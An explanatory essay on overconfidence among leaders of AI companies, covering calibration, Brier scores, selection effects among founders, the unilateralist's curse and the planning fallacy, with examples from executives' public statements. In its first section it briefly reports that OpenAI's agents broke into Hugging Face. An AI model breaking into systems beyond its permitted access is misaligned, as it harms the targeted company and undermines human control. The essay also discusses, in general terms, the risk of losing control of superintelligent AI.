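# Overconfidence among leaders of AI projects: its forms and how to detect it

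## What overconfidence means and how it is measured

Overconfidence is being surer of something than the facts warrant. Psychologists have studied it since at least the 1970s, mostly by giving people quizzes and asking how well they think they did. Researchers have used it to explain wars, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. It matters in artificial intelligence because a few people run the companies that build the most capable systems, and they have to judge how well their plans will work and how safe the systems will be, often before anyone can check.

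On 15 September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made such a judgement on stage at a conference in San Francisco. He said he was "very confident" in "our company's ability", which he immediately widened to "our industry's ability", to develop AI safely. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘Confident’ Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) takes him to mean without significant harm to the public.

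To show that remark to be overconfident, a critic would need to know how sure Altman was, over what period, and what he would count as a failure. Its tone isn't enough, because "very confident" may have been about right if AI companies do manage to avoid serious harm. What counts as a failure is already in dispute. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus plays the episode down as a drill that a person at OpenAI launched and that a physical firewall would have stopped. Another reader could take the same break-in as exactly what "safely" rules out.

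### Three kinds of overconfidence

The usual vocabulary comes from *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, a 2008 psychology paper by Moore and Healy. The paper found that researchers had used "overconfidence" for three different errors.

Overestimation is rating one's performance or chance of success higher than it is, as when a student thinks she got five answers right but got three. Overplacement is rating oneself higher relative to others than the facts allow, as when she thinks she came first although half the class beat her. Overprecision is being surer of a belief than its accuracy warrants. It is clearest when people give ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answer, and the answer falls outside them more than 10% of the time.

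Altman's remark is mainly a claim about the chance of success, so if it is wrong, the error is overestimation. The word "very" adds a claim about precision. He more or less withdrew any claim to be better than his rivals when he switched from talking about his company to talking about his industry, so the remark can contain little overplacement.

The distinction would be pedantic if the errors always came together, but they don't. Moore and Healy had 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, some easy, some middling and some very hard. Before and after each quiz the students gave a probability to every possible score from 0 to 10, for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. These are the averages after the students had taken a quiz but before they saw the answers, in points out of ten:

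| Quiz | Actual score | Score students thought they had | Overestimation | Overplacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The overplacement column accounts for real differences between people. It shows how far ahead of the other person a student believed she was, minus how far ahead she actually was. On hard quizzes, students thought they had done about twice as well as they had, but also thought they had done worse than others when they hadn't. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores and overestimated how well they had done compared with others.

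Moore and Healy's explanation does not assume that people are vain. After a quiz, a person has a rough impression of her score and an expectation from beforehand, and a sensible estimate lies between the two. She knows less about how other people did, so her estimate for them stays closer to her earlier expectation. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that she expected everyone to score 5, but everyone, including her, scored 1. If she gives her expectation a weight of 0.2 and her impression 0.8, she guesses 1.8 for herself. If she weights the two equally for others, she guesses 3 for them. She has overestimated her own score by 0.8 points and placed herself 1.2 points below people who did no better.

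Unlike the other errors, overprecision appeared at every level of difficulty. The students' 90% ranges contained the true score 73.1% of the time, and only 55.1% of the time when they were guessing before the quiz. Moore and Healy admit that their theory does little to explain this. Practice did not help much with the other errors. Over 18 rounds with full feedback, the students showed no steady improvement in estimating their own scores.

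It is unclear how much of this applies to someone running an AI company. Moore and Healy call their data illustrative, and their quizzes tested trivia rather than engineering. Their theory also leaves out motive, and an executive has many reasons to want a particular answer to be true. The hard-quiz result is still a useful warning, because keeping control of a system much more capable than its makers looks like a hard task. On hard tasks, people can be quite modest about how they compare with others while badly overrating their own chances. A leader's willingness to admit that a rival's team is just as good therefore does not show that the leader understands the problem well.

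Evidence of one kind of overconfidence is therefore not evidence of another. In *Overconfidence*, Collins gives the example of drivers who think they are better than average. Their belief is not evidence that overestimation led an executive into a disastrous merger.

Overprecision can sometimes be detected before the results are in. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, describes asking readers of his website for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question asked what percentage of the human entrants an off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. The answers were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them could turn out right, whatever happened, although anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer by giving a range of 0 to 100. Carlini saw the same pattern across all the questions, both among readers who expected AI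 to put everyone out of work and among those who thought it a fad, which suggests that overprecision isn't limited to one camp. The method shows that many readers must have been overprecise but can't identify which ones, and his readers aren't a representative sample of any particular group.

### Calibration and the Brier score

It is hard to judge overconfidence from a single remark, so the usual approach is to collect many. Calibration is how closely a person's stated probabilities match how often their claims come true. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred claims a 90% probability, about ninety come true.

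Suppose a chief executive makes ten claims about her company's coming year, each with 90% confidence, and six come true. She was overconfident, and a score that meteorologists devised can measure by how much. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a paper from the US Weather Bureau, addressed how to grade a forecaster who says "70% chance of rain". The Brier score in its common form takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages the squares over all the forecasts. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

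Each of the executive's six hits adds a penalty of (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each of her four misses adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The total is 3.30, for a mean of 0.33. If she had given each claim 60%, each hit would have added 0.16 and each miss 0.36, for a mean of 0.24. Her actual mean is also worse than the 0.25 she would have received by answering 50% to every claim.

A little algebra shows where the extra cost comes from. If someone gives the same probability *p* to every claim, and a share *q* of them comes true, the score equals

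(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first part is the penalty for bad calibration, which is zero if she announces 60% and 0.3², or 0.09, if she announces 90%. The second part is 0.24 here whatever she announces. The score is also hard to game, because a forecaster expects the best score when she announces the probability she believes.

A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who gave each of these ten claims a 60% chance would be perfectly calibrated, since six came true, but the forecasts would not help anyone tell which claims were sound. Someone who gave 90% to the six that came true and 10% to the other four would have a Brier score of 0.01.

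Many statements by AI leaders can't be used in such a calculation. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. Time noted that the term has no universally accepted definition, and Altman gave no date. He was more specific that December in his anniversary essay, OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), where he called it "almost certain" that the company will build superintelligence within ten more years. That sets a deadline of the end of 2035, and "almost certain" presumably means about 95%, but scoring the prediction still requires an agreed test for superintelligence.

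### What overconfidence is not

Knowingly pursuing a project that will probably fail is easily confused with overconfidence, and the same essay contains a good example. Looking back on OpenAI's early days, Altman says the work mattered so much that it was worth doing "even with a small chance of success". A founder who puts her odds at 5% and goes ahead because the prize is large has accepted a risk without making an error of belief. The reasoning Altman describes is coherent, but he was writing ten years later, after the company had prospered, so his memory is poor evidence of the odds anyone gave in 2015. If the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, they have a serious complaint about the decision, but better calibration wouldn't address it.

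Being wrong once is also weak evidence of overconfidence. Someone whose 90% claims are calibrated will get at least one of ten wrong about 65% of the time. She would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time, so that result is much stronger evidence. Both figures assume that the claims are independent, but claims about one company in one year seldom are, because a single technical setback can make half of them wrong.

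In *AI #194*, the newsletter writer thezvi argues that people who warn that AI could transform the world in 2027 should lose some credibility, but not all of it, if that year passes quietly. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, events arrive later than the median estimate half the time. He has an obvious stake in this argument, but it is right, and it applies equally to optimistic executives. Likewise, one success doesn't prove that the confidence behind it was justified. Collins observes that in stories about overconfidence causing someone's downfall, hardly anyone measured the confidence beforehand.

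Promotion is harder to separate from overconfidence, because a leader who believes a claim too strongly and one who says more than he believes may make the same statement. Marcus says outlandish claims are "practically in the job description" of a modern chief executive. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Kristian Kersting, who says the companies have made big investments "and they have to pay off". Kersting reads even their warnings of danger as a sales pitch, since customers would depend on the seller of a product too dangerous for anyone else to handle. Sean O hEigeartaigh of Cambridge University more charitably tells Barfield that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to work at the companies relying on them, which would mean their claims are sincere.

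A leader could sincerely overrate a plan and also express more confidence in it than they feel. It matters which problem predominates, because the remedies differ. Practice at forecasting might help a leader who sincerely overrates a plan, but it would not help one whose private estimate was already sound.

Public statements can't settle whether a leader is overconfident, partly because executives aren't paid for giving honest probabilities. Moore and Healy paid their students by a rule closely related to the Brier score. Students earned $2 for full certainty in the right score and nothing for full certainty in a wrong one, so they made the most money on average by reporting honest probabilities. Executives speak to investors, recruits and regulators, who reward different things.

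A listener can't tell from these statements whether the speaker puts the chance of disaster at 1% or 20%. The day before Altman's remark in San Francisco, Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman had warned that a loss of control over AI, or too much concentration of power, could derail progress. In November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he also said that Meta had "rigorous processes to make sure every step we take is safe". Neither man is necessarily contradicting himself, since one can think a danger is real and one's own precautions are adequate.

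How people act when errors are penalized is somewhat better evidence than how sure they say they are. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* reports experiments that penalized errors in one direction more than the other and measured how far people shifted their guesses. An unsure person should shift a lot, much as a traveller who doesn't know the traffic leaves early for a flight. People shifted less than their knowledge justified.

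OpenAI said it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). A leader who was certain that existing safeguards were enough would have had less reason to wait. But the accounts of costs and motives come from the companies themselves, and a pause can impress regulators as well as reduce risk. It is fair to read these delays as a sign of some real doubt, but hard to say how much.

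### Whose confidence matters, and when

The leaders of an AI project are its founders, chief executive, chief scientist and heads of safety. Their private estimates turn into decisions about what the company builds, how fast it moves and when a system is safe enough to use. If a head of safety is overprecise, the company may release something it should have held back, whereas even extreme overprecision among Carlini's readers would have no consequences.

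That is tolerable for most business decisions, because a company whose product fails can absorb the loss and revise its estimate. Some AI failures may not allow a revision. OpenAI wrote in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control over the future, which only makes sense if the company regards that loss as permanent. Marcus disagrees, at least about present systems, which he says people can still shut off if they want to. If he is right, companies can keep learning by trial and error for a while longer.

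Small errors in confidence have large effects when a failure would be final. A leader who believes that each major step is 99% safe when the true figure is 90% understates the danger tenfold. Over ten such steps, she expects about a 90% chance of getting through, but the real chance is about 35%. The mistake would barely affect her Brier score, which would average 0.098 per step, against 0.090 for someone who had the odds exactly right. She also could not build up a record that exposed the error, because the first failure could be final.

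## Why confident people end up leading AI projects

People who lead AI projects got there partly by believing that their projects could work. Others thought the same ideas were hopeless and did something else. This sorting can produce overconfident leaders even if nobody is vain or biased towards optimism.

### Selection without bias

Suppose a venture has a true 10% chance of success, and many capable people consider starting it. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate. The errors are easiest to handle in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or about −2.2 in log-odds, and a 50% chance is 0. Suppose each person's estimate is −2.2 plus a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Then half the people guess too low and half too high, and about two thirds land between 2% and 33%.

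Now suppose that only people who put the chance above 50% go ahead. To do so, a candidate has to overestimate the log-odds by 2.2, or about 1.46 standard deviations, and about 7 in 100 do. Their average estimate, calculated in log-odds, is about 66%, although the true chance is still 10%. An interviewer who met only these founders would think that candidates in general were far too optimistic, even though half of the original candidates had underestimated the chance.

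A careful candidate could correct for this. Suppose she knows that the chances of success for ventures like hers centre on 10%, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and that her own estimates have an error with a standard deviation of 1.5. Under the standard rule, she gives her own estimate a weight of 1²/(1² + 1.5²), or about 0.31, and the typical figure the rest. If she first thought her chances were 66%, she now thinks they are about 21%, and she stays out. Her first estimate would have to be above 99% for her to end up above 50%. To use this rule, she has to know how such ventures usually do and how noisy her own judgement is, and someone founding an AI company in 2015 had little basis for either number.

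People don't seem to make this correction unprompted. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Feiler, Tong and Ivantsova, reports four studies in which students and managers failed to account for being more likely to choose an option they had overestimated. The inflated estimate comes before the choice, unlike when people talk themselves into a decision they have already made. The effect grows with uncertainty about the options, according to The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Tuck School of Business professor Daniel Feiler* (2017), so it should be large when a team is building something nobody has built before.

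The same sorting can happen within one person's choices. Van den Steen (2004) argues in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* that someone who picks the action she thinks most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one she has overrated than one she has underrated. With the same invented numbers as before, a candidate who looks at ten research plans, each with a true 10% chance of success, has about a 52% chance of rating at least one of them above 50% if her errors are independent. So someone who would probably have rejected any single plan can become a founder by considering enough of them.

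Van den Steen calls these agents rational, but they start from different beliefs (differing priors). Each reasons correctly from her own beliefs and, if she is sure of them, has little reason to move her estimate towards anyone else's. One can doubt whether this is rational, but the mechanism also leads people to expect too often that they will outperform others and to overrate the precision of their estimates, so a single cause can produce all three of Moore and Healy's errors. *Overconfidence by Bayesian-Rational Agents* (Van den Steen, 2011) shows that people give too much weight to information whose precision they overrate, and that the resulting overprecision tends to grow as they collect more data.

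Selection also affects which projects go ahead at all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who care only about the common good, each of whom could take an action alone that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With *N* people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50% for four people and 58% for five. Whether the action happens depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further above the true value when there are more people.

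Their remedy resembles the shrinkage above. Each person should act only if her estimate exceeds a higher threshold, which in one version of the model is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Letting only the tallest person decide is cruder but works nearly as well in their five-person case, because height is unrelated to optimism. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the curse depends on agents who ignore their own error. That is correct, and Bostrom and colleagues discuss the point, but the experiments on students and managers suggest that such agents are common.

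### Evidence from entrepreneurs

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 entrepreneurs about their chances of success. As Hogarth and Karelaia report in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, 81% put their own chance at 70% or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39% thought a business like theirs had a chance that high.

How bad this looks depends on what counts as failure. Hogarth and Karelaia cite one estimate that 75% of new businesses don't survive more than five years. They also cite work showing that about half of firms close within four years, but that owners considered only about two thirds of those firms unsuccessful. That implies a failure rate of 33%, which makes a 70% chance of success a reasonable estimate. The third who were certain of success are harder to defend. The gap between 81% and 39% is also harder to defend, though selection would produce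 roughly that gap, because people who think their business is no better than average have less reason to start it.

The survey also missed everyone who had considered starting a business and decided against it. Hogarth and Karelaia ran simulations to test how much that omission matters. Their simulated candidates varied in skill and judged their own skill imprecisely. In the toughest market, success required skill in about the top 16%. Even when candidates underrated themselves by 0.9 standard deviations on average, 22.4% of those who entered failed, and most entrants still overrated their skill. High confidence among founders is therefore poor evidence that entrepreneurs are unusually biased people. But somebody deciding whether to trust a particular founder's estimate should discount it either way, because an estimate that is too high by chance is as misleading as one inflated by vanity.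 In the model, this overconfidence is worst when people judge their own skill least accurately, such as after a technological change.

In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Camerer and Lovallo tried to isolate the role of competition. Participants decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. Their payoffs depended on rank, which the experimenters set by chance in one condition and by a test of skill in the other. More people entered when rank depended on skill. Most participants had forecast the number of entrants without bias, so they knew the market would be crowded but seem to have misjudged how skilled the other entrants would be. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect". Collins explains that people who had volunteered because they thought themselves skilled forgot that the others had volunteered for the same reason. A good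 club chess player makes the same mistake if she expects to finish high in a tournament and forgets that weak players seldom enter one.

There are two difficulties in applying this to AI. Hogarth and Karelaia point out that where places are few, a person with some idea of her own skill has better grounds for entering than a person facing a lottery, so the extra entry doesn't prove overconfidence. The second difficulty seems more serious to anyone who thinks safe superintelligence is a hard problem. In a 2007 experiment described by Collins, Moore and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task and found too many entrants in markets that looked easy and too few in markets that looked hard. Neglect of rivals may therefore explain little about the first AI laboratories, though it might explain more about companies that entered after others had shown that the technology sells.

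### The founders of AI companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if built with anything like present methods, apply the selection argument to AI. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that some people already worried in 2015 that aligning a superintelligence (making it pursue what its makers intend) might be difficult in the way that rocket launches are, but that "none of them founded OpenAI."

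Some founders of AI companies have warned that AI could be catastrophic, which may seem to contradict the idea that confident people end up leading AI projects. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk called AI "far more dangerous than nukes" before he started an AI company. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the probability of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization, but he said this in a recent interview, so it is weak evidence of what he believed when he started the company.

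These quotations show that fear did not keep people out. They don't quite refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose claim is about how hard the problem is to solve. Altman may have thought the danger was grave and still expected a competent team to avert it. Legg's figures are harder to reconcile with that expectation, because someone who allows for a 50% chance of extinction can't think the problem is easy.

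The claim could also become impossible to test. Yudkowsky and Soares say the people who "genuinely understood" the threat didn't start AI companies. If starting a company is treated as proof that the founder never understood the threat, no founder could be a counterexample. A fair test would use what each founder wrote about the difficulty of alignment before starting the company. Yudkowsky and Soares say they spoke to many of the founders beforehand. Those conversations may give them good evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

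Musk's case suggests a different sort of selection. He said in June 2025 that he had come to see that AI was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Someone who reasons like that can start a company while thinking the odds are poor. But she has to believe that her taking part makes things better, or at least no worse, and founders express that belief when they claim to be the careful ones. As with the 10% venture, if many people honestly guess how much their own entry would help, those who enter will tend to have guessed too high.

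The critics are a self-selected group too. In Hogarth and Karelaia's simulations, the people who stayed out underrated themselves on average. Those who never tried to build anything because they thought alignment close to hopeless probably include some who were too pessimistic, and Yudkowsky and Soares belong to the group that stayed out. The average view of everyone who was well informed at the time, whether they went ahead or not, would be a better guide than either camp, but it would be hard to recover now. A poll of the companies able to build advanced AI would not capture it, since, as Bostrom and colleagues observe of such votes in general, some people lack the ability only because they judged the project bad and stopped working towards it.

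### Selection after the founding

Founders still need money, and Hogarth and Karelaia cite research in which venture capitalists appeared to give the most weight to the management team, including the entrepreneur's self-confidence. Suppose two founders pitch the same plan, and one says 66% while the other, after making her correction, says 21%. An investor who can't check either number will find the first pitch easier to back, so the second founder must exaggerate or risk losing the money.

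AI complicates this because alarm could also attract money. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that in 2015 a talented executive could raise a few tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue. By their account, people who went further and called the danger unacceptable met with little sympathy. They are describing their own disappointment, and their claim about funding is a guess. If they are right, investors were choosing people who could describe the danger vividly and still propose to build AI.

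If O hEigeartaigh is right about who joins these companies, recruitment also selects for confidence, and agreement within a company is then less informative than it appears. If everyone joined because they put the chance of success above 50%, a chief executive who asks a hundred colleagues whether the plan will probably work should expect all of them to say yes, even if the true chance is 10%.

The effect of past success is less clear. In Hogarth and Karelaia's simulations, the entrants who failed had overrated themselves more than those who succeeded, so the market removed some of the overconfidence. They also cite a study by Bonnefon, Hilton and Molian of entrepreneurs on a management course, in which the more successful ones were less overconfident. But success filters out overconfidence only to the extent that it depends on skill. In the example of the 10% venture, every founder has the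 same true chance, so those who succeed are just as overconfident as those who fail, and they now have a past success to cite.

Van den Steen (2002), in *Skill or Luck?*, also shows that agents with differing priors will credit their own successes to skill, and blame their failures on luck, more than an outsider would. Suppose a founder thinks there is a 50% chance she has a gift that raises her chance of success from the ordinary 10% to 90% (these numbers are invented too). After one success, she should be 90% sure she has the gift, while an outsider who thinks one founder in twenty has it should be only 32% sure. Both have applied the rules of probability correctly. Van den Steen adds that such biases hinder learning. This is especially worrying if investors trust a founder with a larger and riskier project because the last one went well.

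### Whether society gains from overconfident founders

Some people argue that this overconfidence is good for society, because a society needs many failures to get a few successes. The argument is strongest where founders keep only a small part of what they create, because overconfidence then makes up for a reward that is too small to get them to start. Suppose a hundred ventures cost 1 each and ten of them succeed, each producing benefits worth 30, of which the founder keeps 5. Society gains 200 after costs. A founder who knows that her chance of success is 10% expects to get back only 0.5 on the 1 she spends, so she doesn't start. If she believes that her chance is 66%, she expects 3.3 and goes ahead.

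Hogarth and Karelaia reject the argument for overconfidence. In their simulations, moving from strong underconfidence to strong overconfidence cut missed opportunities by 52% in the largest market and 19% in the smallest, but it also produced more failures. Better knowledge of one's own skill reduced both. That is a good reason to prefer accuracy where it is available, but their model leaves out the benefits to other people that the case for overconfidence depends on.

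History gives the argument some support. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and that under their principle of deferring to the group, Daniel Ellsberg apparently should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that some excess boldness brought them closer to the right level. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so the same boldness could be too much today.

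The argument fails when the losses fall on people who had no say. If each of the ninety failures also does 3 units of damage to bystanders, the hundred ventures together produce a loss of 70. The founder's own calculation is unchanged, so her overconfidence makes her as ready to start the venture as before. Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, most of which belonged to other people.

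Even the favourable version of the calculation depends on a hundred separate attempts, so that the ten successes can make up for the rest. After an AI failure of the kind that Altman and Legg described, there would be no later successes to make up for it.

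## Planning from the way the project is meant to go

Selection can produce overconfident leaders even if nobody is biased, but people are usually too optimistic when they forecast their own projects. They plan how the project should go and then treat the plan as a prediction.

### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this error the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*. They noticed that scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after missing many earlier deadlines. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but people often make the same mistake even when underestimating is against their interests.

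Planners make this error when they break a project into parts, picture each part going as intended, and add up the times. Each estimate may be reasonable, because any one setback is unlikely. But a construction project, for example, finishes on time only if there is no strike, storm or late delivery.

Suppose a project has ten consecutive stages (the numbers here are invented). Each takes four weeks if nothing goes wrong and has a one in five chance of a twelve-week delay. The most likely time for every stage is four weeks, so the planner forecasts 40 weeks. If the delays are independent, the project has about an 11% chance of finishing by then. On average, such a project takes 64 weeks. Adding a quarter to the schedule, making it 50 weeks, wouldn't improve the chances, because a single delay takes the project to 52. Kahneman and Tversky say that such margins are rarely adequate, because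 people start from the original plan and adjust too little.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured this error in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an undergraduate thesis to predict when they would hand it in, when they would do so if everything went as well as it possibly could, and when if everything went as poorly as it possibly could.

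| Forecast | Average number of days forecast | Students who finished by their forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. More than half missed even their worst-case date. The forecasts were still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77).

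In a second study, of everyday tasks, students were on average 74% sure they would finish a piece of schoolwork by the time they named, but 37% did. Students who knew in advance that the experimenters would check their forecasts were just as optimistic, so a wish to impress the experimenters probably doesn't explain the result.

A third study asked students to think aloud while they made a forecast. About 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the task, 3% what might go wrong, and 1% past problems. When the experimenters asked directly, most students could remember missing an earlier forecast. But they blamed their own lateness on causes that were more temporary and more specific to the project than those they gave for a friend's. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who got nothing done last weekend because his in-laws visited, but expects to finish everything this weekend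 because they are away.

Reminding people of their record doesn't fix this by itself. In a fourth study, students forecast when they would complete a one-hour computer exercise. Some first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. On average, they predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3, only slightly better than the 5.5 and 6.8 days of students who had recalled nothing. A third group also worked out the finish date their usual habits implied and described a plausible way they could end up finishing then. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Their individual forecasts still missed by about two days, as in the other groups, so the extra steps removed the average optimism without making individual forecasts more accurate.

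These studies looked at students with small tasks, and a thesis is very different from an AI company's work. But *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, says that researchers have found it in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, and Kahneman and Tversky cite similar errors by engineers estimating repairs to power stations. In the last of the 1994 studies, however, observers overestimated how long other people would take, so someone who judges an AI company's schedule from outside may be too pessimistic about it.

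### The inside view and the outside view

Expertise in forecasting doesn't prevent the error either. In 1976 Kahneman was leading a team writing a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months, he and Dan Lovallo recall in a passage reproduced in the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*.

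He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team slightly below average. Until then Fox had been as optimistic as everyone else, even though he knew how the other teams had done. He hadn't connected that knowledge with his own forecast. The team carried on as before and finished the textbook about eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the book.

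The team took the inside view in its original estimates, basing them on the details of the project and its plan. Fox took the outside view, which starts from how similar projects, called the reference class, turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique, so they neglect the statistics of the past and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

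The outside view can allow for trouble that nobody would think to put in a plan. Divorces, illnesses and disputes with officials delayed the textbook, and similar problems had presumably delayed the other teams, so their completion times already included them. Fox was speaking from memory about a handful of cases, and Kahneman says in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the accuracy of the forecast was surely a fluke. Kahneman claims only that a well-chosen reference class gives a rough idea of where the answer lies, which can be enough to show that a plan is far off.

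### Overruns in IT projects

Records of finished IT projects suggest that planners are not always too optimistic about cost. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared final costs with estimates for 4,677 projects at private firms and public agencies, and found that the median project came in on budget. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) likewise found that the typical project in a sample of 1,355 from the public sector had no cost overrun, although it took 24% longer than expected.

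The average project, however, cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a minority ran far over budget. According to a later *Author's clarification* (2023), 1,870 of the projects ran over budget, and 495 of them, about 11% of the whole sample, cost more than twice the estimate. The worst was a small job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. An earlier sample of 1,471 projects shows a similar pattern. *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2013) reports an average overrun of 27% in that sample, but one project in six ran over by 200% on average.

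Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a curve called a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their estimate. On that curve, the share of those projects that cost more than *x* times the estimate is

(*x*/2)^−1.3.

About 12% of the projects that double in cost therefore go on to exceed ten times the estimate. The curve also implies that projects that pass twice their estimate end up, on average, at nearly nine times the estimate, and those that pass four times end up at about seventeen. If overruns followed a bell curve, a project that far over budget would probably be near its final cost, but under the power law its manager should expect the cost to rise much further.

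The proposed cause of the long tail is that the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so trouble in one part spreads. Flyvbjerg and colleagues simulated projects with 300 components, let one component go over budget, and passed the overrun on to the components linked to it. The simulated costs had a similar long tail. But the researchers let the initial overrun reach 280 times the cost of a component, so they built some of the extreme results into the simulation. The explanation is still plausible. If it is right, the ten-stage example above understates the risk, because delays in linked stages would tend to occur together and make the worst cases worse.

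The records probably understate the problem, because they leave out abandoned projects and only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share data. They also don't distinguish the planning fallacy from deliberate underestimates, since the budgets were negotiated inside organizations, where a manager who wants a project approved has a reason to keep the estimate low. They do show that personal experience can mislead a leader. Someone who has run five projects, all roughly on budget, may never have run the kind of project that accounts for most of the losses.

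### One idea that removes the hard part

Some plans have too few steps. In the essay accompanying *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI leaders can't give even a mildly detailed plan for dealing with the known technical difficulties, and tend instead to favour one high-level idea that would prevent them. They compare this to how Linus Pauling, after winning Nobel Prizes in two fields, promoted large doses of vitamin C for everything from cancer to heart disease.

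Elon Musk has proposed building an AI that seeks the truth. In a television interview in April 2023, he said that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. The idea is appealing because if curiosity alone would keep people safe, nobody would have to write down everything people value, which no one has managed to do.

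Musk's company, xAI, can train a model not to talk like a press office. But in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this has little bearing on what the model would pursue if it became superintelligent. Even if the training did produce a superintelligence that valued truth above all else, they think it would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

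A defender could answer that truth need only be one value among several. That would meet the second objection, but the builders would then have to choose the other values and get them into the system, which the idea was supposed to make unnecessary.

Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, proposes what he calls objective-driven AI. Builders would hardwire a system so that it could act only to complete objectives people gave it, within guardrails that include submission to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main account of this idea is a presentation with so few specifics that it is hard to criticize. They have a point, since a builder would need to know, for example, whom the system obeys when two people give it conflicting orders, but a missing detail doesn't show that the approach would fail.

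LeCun has compared making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, which engineers did through decades of refinement rather than by solving every problem in advance. If the comparison holds, it is unreasonable to demand the specifics now. But it holds only if people survive the early failures and can learn from them, and this is what he and his critics really disagree about. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the critics' book, argues that their side isn't settled either.

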